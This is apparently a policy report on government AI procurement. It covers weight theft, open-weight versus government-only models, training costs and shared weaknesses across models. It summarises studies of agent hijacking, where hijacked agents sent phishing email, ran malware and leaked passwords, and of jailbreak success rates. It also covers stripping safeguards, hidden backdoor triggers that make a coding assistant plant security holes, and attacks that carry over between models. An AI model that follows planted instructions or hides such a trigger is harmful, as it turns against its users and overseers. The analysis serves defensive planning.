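Kerckhoffs's advice still helps with the system around the model. An agency that assumes its enemies have the weights would rely on permissions, such as which files the model can open and which actions need a person's approval. Ordinary software enforces these permissions, and the agency can change them in minutes.

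### Nothing left to steal

The table compares what an enemy can do with each kind of model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Before a theft | Send text and read replies, while the developer may be watching | Search the weights for weaknesses in private |
| After a theft nobody has noticed | Search the weights in private, while the agency still assumes that nobody can | The same as before, unless the agency has a private version to steal |
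| After the agency learns of the theft | Keep using the stolen copy until the agency replaces the model | The same as before |

An open-weight model therefore exposes the agency to the same danger all the time, while a closed model exposes it only if a theft occurs. Suppose that the chance of a theft while the agency uses a closed model is p. Suppose also that an enemy with the weights would cause harm H to an unprepared agency, and that good precautions would cut this to a fraction r of H. The expected harm is then:

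- p × H for a closed model without the precautions
- r × H for an open-weight model with them
- p × r × H for a closed model with them

The open-weight model is safer than the closed model without precautions only if r, the share of harm that remains despite the precautions, is smaller than p, the chance of theft. If the chance of theft is 5%, the precautions have to prevent more than 95% of the harm, and if it's 50%, more than half. But a closed model with the same precautions is safer than either, as long as theft isn't certain.

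On this narrow question, the argument supports planning for theft more than open weights. Its supporters can reply that agencies won't pay for strict precautions while they believe the weights are secret, whereas public weights would leave them no excuse. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how officials behave, which the arithmetic can't settle. The closed model's advantage also shrinks as p rises, so an agency that thinks a foreign intelligence service probably has the weights already should treat open and closed models as almost equally exposed.

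### Governments and armies that use open weights

Meta's ordinary terms for its Llama models forbid military use. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on national security. In September 2025 the GSA added Llama to its OneGov program. Llama was already free to download, so the GSA had no price to negotiate and focused on checking that the models met federal requirements.

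OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, under a license that allows almost any use. The smaller model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop with no network connection. In October 2025 EdgeRunner AI, a startup that makes assistants for soldiers, presented a version of the smaller model trained further on military documents. These approvals and products don't show how many federal employees use either family of models.

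Several of the eight companies in the Pentagon's 2026 agreements for classified networks, including OpenAI and NVIDIA, publish open-weight models. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes Reflection as a startup making open-source AI, but Reflection had not yet released a model when TechSpot covered the deals. The War Department announcement doesn't name any models, so the agreements don't show that the Pentagon runs an open-weight model on those networks.

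France's state digital agency, DINUM, built an assistant for civil servants called Albert on open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. The prime minister presented it in April 2024.

The best-known military case outside the United States is ChatBIT, a Chinese tool for military questions and intelligence work. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built it from an early Llama model. Meta replied that its terms forbade this, but it had no way to take the model back. It isn't clear whether the Chinese army put ChatBIT into service.

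### What an agency gains

ChatBIT also shows the main benefit of open-weight models for a government, which is that it can keep using them even if the developer objects. During the June 2026 shutdown, an agency with its own copy of such a model could have kept working as usual.

This protection covers only the version that the agency has downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that new licenses for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It added that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A government could therefore keep its copy of a model but stop receiving updates.

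Open weights are also easier to use on isolated networks. Closed models can run there too, as Claude did, but the vendor has to deliver each release and worry that someone will copy it on the way. Copying an open-weight file does no harm, so the agency only has to check that nobody has altered it, by comparing its hash with that of a trusted copy. RAND's advice to keep few copies of the weights doesn't apply to open models, so a military could put the model on as many ships and laptops as it wants.

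Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this for the US government. The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, about three weeks after the release.

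TechSpot quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that safety and security are "frankly enhanced with open-source". NVIDIA profits when customers buy chips to run their own models, but open models do benefit from outside testing. The agency still needs its own tests, because outside testers won't know its instructions and permissions.

An agency can also change its copy of the model without telling anyone, for instance by training it on examples of planted instructions so that it is harder to mislead. Attackers would then have reason to steal the changed weights, so the agency would again depend partly on secrecy. But a theft would leave the agency only about as exposed as if it had used the public version.

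Private changes also don't prevent a monoculture if everyone starts from the same base model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of March 2026. An attack that works on a popular Qwen model could therefore threaten many products with different names.

### What it has to take on

An enemy can start looking for weaknesses in an open-weight model on the day of its release, often before the agency has finished its own tests. If the agency tried to hide which model it uses, its security would depend on another secret, one that job advertisements and contracts could easily reveal.

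The agency also becomes responsible for defending and maintaining the model. It needs chips, people who can run the model, filters for its inputs and outputs, and someone to watch the logs. It also has to notice, test and install better versions. A large military can do this, but a small civilian office would probably have to rely on a contractor or a central government service. If that service gave every office the same model, the government would have a shared model again.

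Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months. The estimates differ by date and type of task:

- On general ability, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. It later found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier.
- On cyber tasks, UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.
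- The next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

CAISI's general measure gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, choosing the values that best fit all the results. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the test, scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

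Developers' own figures can make the gap look smaller. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only about two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that aren't public, which are harder for a developer to prepare for.

A six-month lag probably matters little for summarizing letters, but it matters more for finding flaws in software and for long tasks in which each step depends on the last. In a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got to step 17, while the top American models averaged 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

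### The strongest open models are Chinese

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI are Chinese, and so are the models behind these estimates. Luong reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights, while the leading American developers keep the weights of their best models closed. In November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls it the largest open-source model in the world. People's Daily is a state newspaper, and a larger model isn't necessarily more capable, but the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers want.

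An American agency that wants open weights therefore has to choose between a Chinese model and a weaker one. If it rules out Chinese models, its lag behind the best closed models is probably longer than the estimates above.

An agency can run a downloaded Chinese model on computers it chooses without sending anything to China, whereas DeepSeek's own app sends text to the company's servers. The weights are only numbers, but some file formats can also contain executable code, so a careful agency would use one that can't. The model's behavior is a more serious concern.

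### What the official tests found

CAISI has tested how easily outsiders can mislead these models. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for prompt injection against an agent.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

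The hijacking figure matters more to an agency, because hijacking lets an outsider turn the model against its user, while jailbreaks mainly help users misuse the model.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the best one for each situation, hiding the text in emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks on each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones.

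Part of that remaining gap may come from filters. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. An agency that added good filters might get better results than GLM-5.2 did in the test. But an enemy with the weights could build stronger attacks than any on a public list.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was still citing the 12-fold figure in a June 2026 report on seven Chinese developers (CNAS, 2026). The figure was a fair warning about DeepSeek's 2025 models, but the GLM-5.2 results a month later show that it doesn't apply to Chinese models in general.

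Other findings concern what outsiders can do with the models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that anyone can strip out the safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Both findings are good reasons to worry about hackers, but a hacker who strips the safeguards from a private copy doesn't change the agency's copy.

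### Hidden tampering

All these tests measure how well a model resists other people's tricks, which is a different problem from tampering. A developer could deliberately train a model to behave well except when a particular trigger appears. For example, a programming assistant might write sound code but add a security hole whenever a file mentions a certain military unit. Such a model could pass every hijacking test, because no outsider has to trick it.

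Testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a random sequence of five, there are 10²⁵ possibilities. Trying a billion per second would take about 300 million years. Researchers with the weights can look for signs of a trigger inside the model, but no known method can prove there isn't one.

CAISI's hijacking and jailbreak figures are not evidence of tampering. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss, which is also true of any other model whose training outsiders can't inspect.

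Censorship in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, shows how a difference like that could go unnoticed. CAISI found that the model was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a test only in English would have missed most of the censorship. This isn't sabotage, and testing in several languages revealed it, but a deliberate trigger could be far narrower than a whole language and therefore harder to detect.

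A dishonest employee or an intruder could also tamper with an American model during training. But an American developer has strong legal and commercial reasons to prevent this, while a Chinese developer might come under pressure from its government to do it. Testing can't rule out that risk, so it's reasonable to keep Chinese models out of military planning and security software even when their test scores are good. A hidden trigger would give an enemy very little if the model only sorts public letters on an isolated computer and a person checks the results.

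## The case for models that only the government holds

If an agency runs a model that no public product uses, a thief who steals the weights from a commercial service doesn't get the agency's model. Supporters of government-exclusive models want this protection for the most sensitive work, such as nuclear weapons research and intelligence analysis. An open-weight model can't provide it, because anyone can get the weights.

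A vendor can train a variant for the government alone or install its existing weights on government machines, or the government can train a model itself. These options differ greatly in cost, and installing existing weights doesn't make a model exclusive.

### A variant for government alone

Anthropic's Claude Gov, a further-trained version of Claude, is the best-known government-only model. The Pentagon also wanted a special version from OpenAI. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published contract documents in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The request was part of an update to a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

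OpenAI told Biddle that it had rejected the clause and that the final contract doesn't contain it. But Biddle's news outlet, The Intercept, had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that the document containing the clause was one. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, so it's unclear what the two sides signed.

The $200 million ceiling covers the whole agreement, including prototypes for logistics and intelligence work, so the training alone should cost less. Startups are trying to build military models for much less. Smack Technologies raised $32 million to build models trained on combat data, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026). Sherman Williams, who invests in such companies, told Defense One that they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". They mostly adapt open models for classified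 settings.

### Briefcases at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has OpenAI model weights on its own supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI had promised "o1 or another o-series model" in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the o3 weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to a magazine passage quoted by van der Weij. By August, Venado was on a classified network. The Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use Venado for national security research, such as studies of how plutonium ages, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

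This arrangement keeps the laboratories' data on their own network, but it doesn't give them exclusive use of the model, because o3 was also available in ChatGPT and to outside software developers. A spy could test documents on the public o3 without stealing anything. Someone who stole o3's weights from a commercial data center would probably have the laboratories' model too, unless OpenAI had altered the copy it delivered. The installation also created another copy to guard.

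Installing a model is cheap if the government already has the computer. Los Alamos already had Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips that it had been running since 2024.

In March 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that the Pentagon was working to "develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools. This meant installing other companies' models rather than training new ones. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, describing the work as bringing "multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments".

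A private instance gives a government even less control over the model. Sandia National Laboratories set up its own ChatGPT in Microsoft's cloud. According to the lab's *SandiaAI chat*, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the staff's questions. But the weights stay in Microsoft's cloud.

### What NIPRGPT and CamoGPT ran on

Descriptions of the US military's earlier chatbots can give the impression that it has already trained its own frontier models. A photo caption in *The DAF's NIPRGPT provides its workforce with a new tool* (Lewis, 2024) calls the Air Force's NIPRGPT a large language model tool "developed by AFRL", the Air Force Research Laboratory. James Mazol, the Pentagon research official, later spoke of "homebrew, bespoke models".

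The laboratory built the software around the model. It hosted open-source models and didn't train them. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) describes NIPRGPT as a platform through which users interact with a language model, but doesn't name the models it offered.

The Army's CamoGPT worked the same way. At one point it ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, according to *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*, and its developers considered that model "expendable" if a better one came along. "Our team does not train LLMs", one of its engineers said in *Army Intelligence* (Comanse, 2025). Eight people ran CamoGPT for 75,000 users. They could not have done this while also training a frontier model.

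The Army has since moved a little closer to having its own model. In August 2026, its AI center and the startup EdgeRunner AI announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model fine-tuned on Army data, including data from CamoGPT. *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, their announcement as carried by IC News, reports up to 37% fewer errors on six Army tests that the partners wrote themselves. It also calls the model "open-weight". If that means anyone can download the finished version, the model isn't exclusive to the government, and if it refers only to the base model, the Army's version is still built on a public model.

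### What public institutions have trained

Public institutions have trained language models from scratch, though none of these models is close to the frontier. The best-documented is Switzerland's Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing center released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Apertus*).

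A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For Apertus this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The team's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴.

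On multilingual tests, the resulting model performed nearly as well as the best models whose developers also publish their data and code. It handles only text, and its developers listed training it to reason step by step as future work.

Other national programs have been smaller. Spain's Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA-40B, a model with 40 billion weights, on about 9 trillion tokens. Singapore's national AI program trained the first version of its SEA-LION model from scratch, with at most 7 billion weights, but built later versions on open models from companies such as Meta and Google. A national model can therefore be derived from a foreign company's model.

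The table compares the two largest of these with commercial models. The ALIA-40B figure comes from the rule of thumb, and the Grok 4 figure is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Operations used in training | Compared with Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| ALIA-40B (Spain, 2025) | About 2 × 10²⁴ | About a third |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, 2025) | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 times |
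| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 74 times |

The leading models of late 2026 have probably used more than Grok 4, but their developers rarely publish such figures.

American government computers can train fairly large models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes training runs on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The biggest model had 220 billion weights, though its name suggests that it uses only about 10 billion of them for any one token. Training kept about 90% of its efficiency when it was scaled from 384 GPU tiles (separate sections of a chip) to 12,288. This figure measures how well the machine can train a model and doesn't show how capable the model is.

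### What it would cost

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, once everything is set up, training the 70-billion-weight Apertus takes about 90 days on 4,096 Grace Hopper chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $18 million to $27 million. Venado, which has the same kind of chip, could train the model in about 144 days if it did nothing else.

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take Venado about 29 years. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, with 10,752 of the same chips, would need about seven. At the same hourly prices, the run would cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion. Newer chips would lower that cost, but failed experiments, staff and the later stages of training would add to it, and the government would have to repeat much of the work every year to keep up.

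Renting access costs far less. The Army's contract for a workspace with many commercial and open models is worth up to $49 million over five years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, the revolutionary AI platform*.

The United States could afford a frontier-sized training run. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, is a $5 billion effort, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). But the money has other uses, including a first-year cohort of 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The program's leader has had to answer reports that the mission was taking funds from other research, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

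The Genesis Mission also relies on commercial vendors. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are contributing to a pool of AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. The program aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, which requires good models but not necessarily ones that only the government holds.

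### Delay and staff

Government copies of commercial models tend to lag behind the public versions. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. By the time Los Alamos announced in late August that o3 was running on its classified network, OpenAI had released GPT-5.

Training a model takes longer still. The main Apertus run lasted several months. Engineers had to deal with a faulty chip driver, an operating system bug that crashed machines, and slow storage. Hardware failed every few hours, so the software saved training progress every 250 steps. The Apertus report credits about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) points to the published code and training recipes. Another government could start from these, but it would still need people who can use them, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

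Toh and Mullins think the US government should accept the "inefficiencies and upfront costs" of rebuilding its own expertise. They would start with the military's data systems and keep buying commercial technology where that makes sense. Their argument supports more skilled staff, which the government could have without training its own frontier model.

An assistant's usefulness depends on its features as well as its model. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or use the assistant inside an inbox. An exclusive model would need the same features, and the government would have to pay to build them or adapt a vendor's.

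### Fewer testers and a false sense of secrecy

Millions of people use a public model, and some of them report its failures. An exclusive model has far fewer users and probably no outside researchers. Suppose each tester has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that somebody finds it is about 5% with 50 testers (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and more than 99% with 5,000.

Supporters can reply that testers' skill matters more than their number. The government's testers could have access to the model's weights, which would make each of them far more effective than a member of the public. They could also start with flaws that people have already found in a public model if the exclusive model descends from it, though not if the exclusive model was trained from scratch.

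Officials might also trust an exclusive model too much. An employee or contractor could leak the weights, and an agency that considers this impossible may give the model permissions it would never give a public one. The best response to this risk is to follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which here means designing the system to stay secure even if the weights leak, and to treat their secrecy as an extra layer of protection.

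Shared lineage is a harder problem for variants, because many attacks built on the public model may survive further training.

### Who can check the government's model

Keeping a model from adversaries also keeps it from the public. Biddle's documents raise a concern about state power, because an official giving an unlawful order might want a model that rarely refuses. A model's refusals are a much weaker safeguard than a human analyst, who can object or report the order to an inspector general. But removing the refusals makes it easier for a few officials to do what once needed many people's cooperation. Outsiders can at least test what a public model refuses.

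Toh and Mullins worry more about private power. They argue that the military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited ability to oversee systems that affect life-and-death decisions. They also argue that government expertise would help restore democratic control. Both concerns are reasonable. Moving a model from a company to the Pentagon gives elected officials more control over it, but doesn't by itself give Congress or the courts any way to examine it. A government that wants exclusive models could let cleared inspectors from outside the executive branch test them.

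### When exclusivity buys security

Keeping a model exclusive to the government helps only if stealing the public model doesn't also expose the government's. Suppose a vendor has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and a government data center has an independent 1% chance. Suppose also that a thief with the public weights has a 50% chance of building a working attack on a further-trained variant of the public model, and no chance against a separately trained model.

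| Arrangement | Yearly chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| Public weights, at the vendor only | 5% |
| Public weights, also installed on government machines | 6% |
| Variant of the public model, held only by the government | 3.5% |
| Separately trained model, held only by the government | 1% |
| Separately trained model, with a copy stored beside the vendor's public one | 6% |

The last row assumes that a thief who gets into the vendor's network takes both models. Separate training therefore achieves little without separate custody of the weights. The vendor would have to train the exclusive model on isolated machines, hand over the weights and delete its own copies. It could then repair or improve the model only by getting the weights back. The 1% figure is also too low if some attacks carry over to separately trained models.

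The task must also be one that an older or weaker model can do. Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center at MIT, trained a model on binary code, the form in which computers run programs. The model had 350 million weights, 1/200 as many as Apertus, and training it took at most 256 GPUs, according to *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). An agency could afford to train a model of that size from scratch, keep it on one secure network and replace it regularly.

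A weaker model is sometimes the better choice. Williams told Defense One that a model "85% as capable" that works on a poor battlefield connection beats a stronger one in a data center that troops can't reach. But a government-only model is a poor choice for finding flaws in unfamiliar software, because an adversary with the newest commercial model would have the advantage.

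## Whether one attack works on several models

Models from different companies may share weaknesses, because they are trained on much of the same text and some are trained on one another's answers. An attack built on one vendor's stolen model may therefore work on the others, although the three-vendor estimates assumed it would fail.

### Background: shared judgment without an attacker

Two papers on automated decisions provide background, though neither involves an attacker. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) considered two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly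 natural conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough that each firm gains by using them, whatever the other does, yet the two firms together would hire better people by relying on their own less accurate rankings.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second gets the runner-up from a list whose mistakes already affected the first choice. With its own ranking, it might find a strong applicant the algorithm had underrated. The theorem applies to decisions that affect one another, so it has little bearing on two agencies that summarize different letters. It is more relevant to an agency that uses one model to check another, because the check is less useful if both models make the same mistakes.

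Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. They divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people independently, both would fail 1% of people. If both actually fail 3%, the ratio is 3.

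Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular jobs, did not always raise it, which surprised the researchers. The method of adaptation made a large difference. Training only a small final layer on top of the shared model led to more similar outcomes than retraining the whole model. The models were small and did narrow tasks, so the figures don't apply to today's chatbots.

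A proof in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) helps explain why problems are hard to fix when several models learn from one dataset. Suppose one document in 1,000 is of some rare type, and the models all learn from the same 1,000 documents. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the set contains no document of that type, and then every model may get such documents wrong. If three models learned from three separate sets of that size, the chance that all three sets lacked the type would be about 5%. Retraining on the same data can fix mistakes caused by chance events during training, but only more data can fill a gap in the data. Frontier developers have far more text than this, but they all draw heavily on the public internet, and rare cases missing from it could be missing from all their datasets.

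### How often models make the same mistakes

In 2025 two research groups measured how similar large language models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
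|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Using models from different companies helped only a little. In the Stanford data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by more than 5 points when one of the two models was more accurate by one standard deviation.

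Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, stood out because they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. An agency that bought both would have had practically the same mistakes from two vendors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether mistakes become more alike as models improve. Good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure has to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In a simplified form it is

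κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. κ is 0 for models whose mistakes are independent and 1 for models that always agree. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

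Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the increase.

Shared mistakes make the best models from several companies less useful as checks on one another. In a related experiment, models that graded other models' answers gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy. But some of the measured overlap could come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two strong models may both give the correct answer, and the test will record a shared mistake.

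*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. These figures exaggerate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

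All these studies concern mistakes that models make when no one is attacking them. Two models could share gaps in their knowledge but respond differently to an instruction hidden in an invoice. Shared mistakes are a reason to suspect shared weaknesses, but only testing the same attacks on several models can show whether those weaknesses exist.

### Counting the attacks that a group of models can withstand

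Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, asked how many different attacks it takes to compromise a group of models. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), is

SAR = k / M,

where M is the number of models in the group and k is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of them. A low SAR means that a few attacks are enough, because the models share weaknesses.

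Suppose that a government runs four models, A to D, and that an attacker has three attacks:

| Attack | Models it compromises |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C |
| 2 | C and D |
| 3 | B |

No single attack compromises all four models, but attacks 1 and 2 together compromise them all. For the whole group, k is 2 and SAR is 2/4, or 0.5. Attack 1 alone compromises three quarters of the group, so for that share SAR is 1/4, or 0.25.

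Now suppose the attacker needs a separate attack for each model. Compromising all four takes four attacks, and SAR is 1. A test that attacked each model separately could give the two groups the same score, because every model in both groups is vulnerable to something. SAR shows that compromising the second group takes twice as many attacks.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three groups of 20 small programs that recognize handwritten digits. The programs in the most varied group differed in design, training and random starting point. Compromising this group clearly took the most attacks when the limit on how much an attacker could alter an image was strictest. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on labels produced by a single "teacher" program. This greatly reduced the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the group but barely changed the success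 rate against individual programs, so testing each program separately would have missed the new danger.

### What a shared teacher did to language models

The same researchers then tested two groups of open-weight language models. One had eight models from five providers, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which EdgeRunner AI adapted for soldiers. The other had five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The researchers trained each group on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they measured the average number of attacks it took to get the models to comply with a harmful request, using a set of 100 requests.

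| Group and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1's answers | After Claude's answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all compromised | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, half compromised | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, all compromised | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, half compromised | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

After both rounds of training, an attacker needed about 29% fewer attacks to compromise every model in the group of eight and 47% fewer to compromise every model in the group of six. The first teacher had the greater effect on the group of eight and the second on the group of six, so neither was consistently worse.

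It is also worrying that, before any of this training, about two attacks on average were enough to compromise half of the eight models. The models came from five providers, but they were not all independent obstacles to an attacker.

These results are the best direct evidence that a shared teacher can create shared weaknesses, but they have several limits.

The attacks made models answer harmful requests, but an agency has more reason to fear instructions planted in its documents. None of the models was working as an office agent that could read files and take actions. The models were also open and fairly small, and they ran without the filters that commercial products usually have.

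The researchers had full access to every model in a group and searched for attacks that worked on several at once. Someone who steals one company's weights has full access to only one closed model, so they would probably need more attacks than the researchers did.

The six models started without safety training, and the researchers also counted a model as compromised if it complied with a harmful request that contained no attack. Training on a teacher's answers might therefore have lowered the count by making the models more compliant in general, without giving them the same weaknesses. In another experiment, on ten small models, SAR fell by 15.0% while individual robustness fell by only 5.3%, which suggests that general compliance doesn't explain everything. A stronger test would compare models trained on a common teacher with models that each had a different teacher.

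Finally, the counts are upper estimates, so the groups may be easier to compromise than the table suggests. The smallest set of attacks is too hard to find exactly, so the researchers looked for an attack that worked on as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. Even if every search found the best attack, the count for eight models could be up to about three times the true minimum.

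### Tests on commercial models

For a government worried about theft, the most relevant tests check whether attacks that worked on one company's model also work on another's. The results vary widely.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports the most reassuring results. It tested attacks built on a small Qwen model against closed models acting as office assistants. The attacks worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were mostly gibberish tuned to one model, which may explain why they rarely worked on the others.

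In the same experiments, a search that could only read the small model's replies succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 24% for the one that used its weights. The main benefit of stolen weights may be that a thief can practice attacks on the model privately and without limit.

Other attacks developed on open models have transferred better to other models. *SEAL* (2026) describes attacks that remained effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, although one of the two types tested depended more on the particular model. A low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that other kinds will fail.

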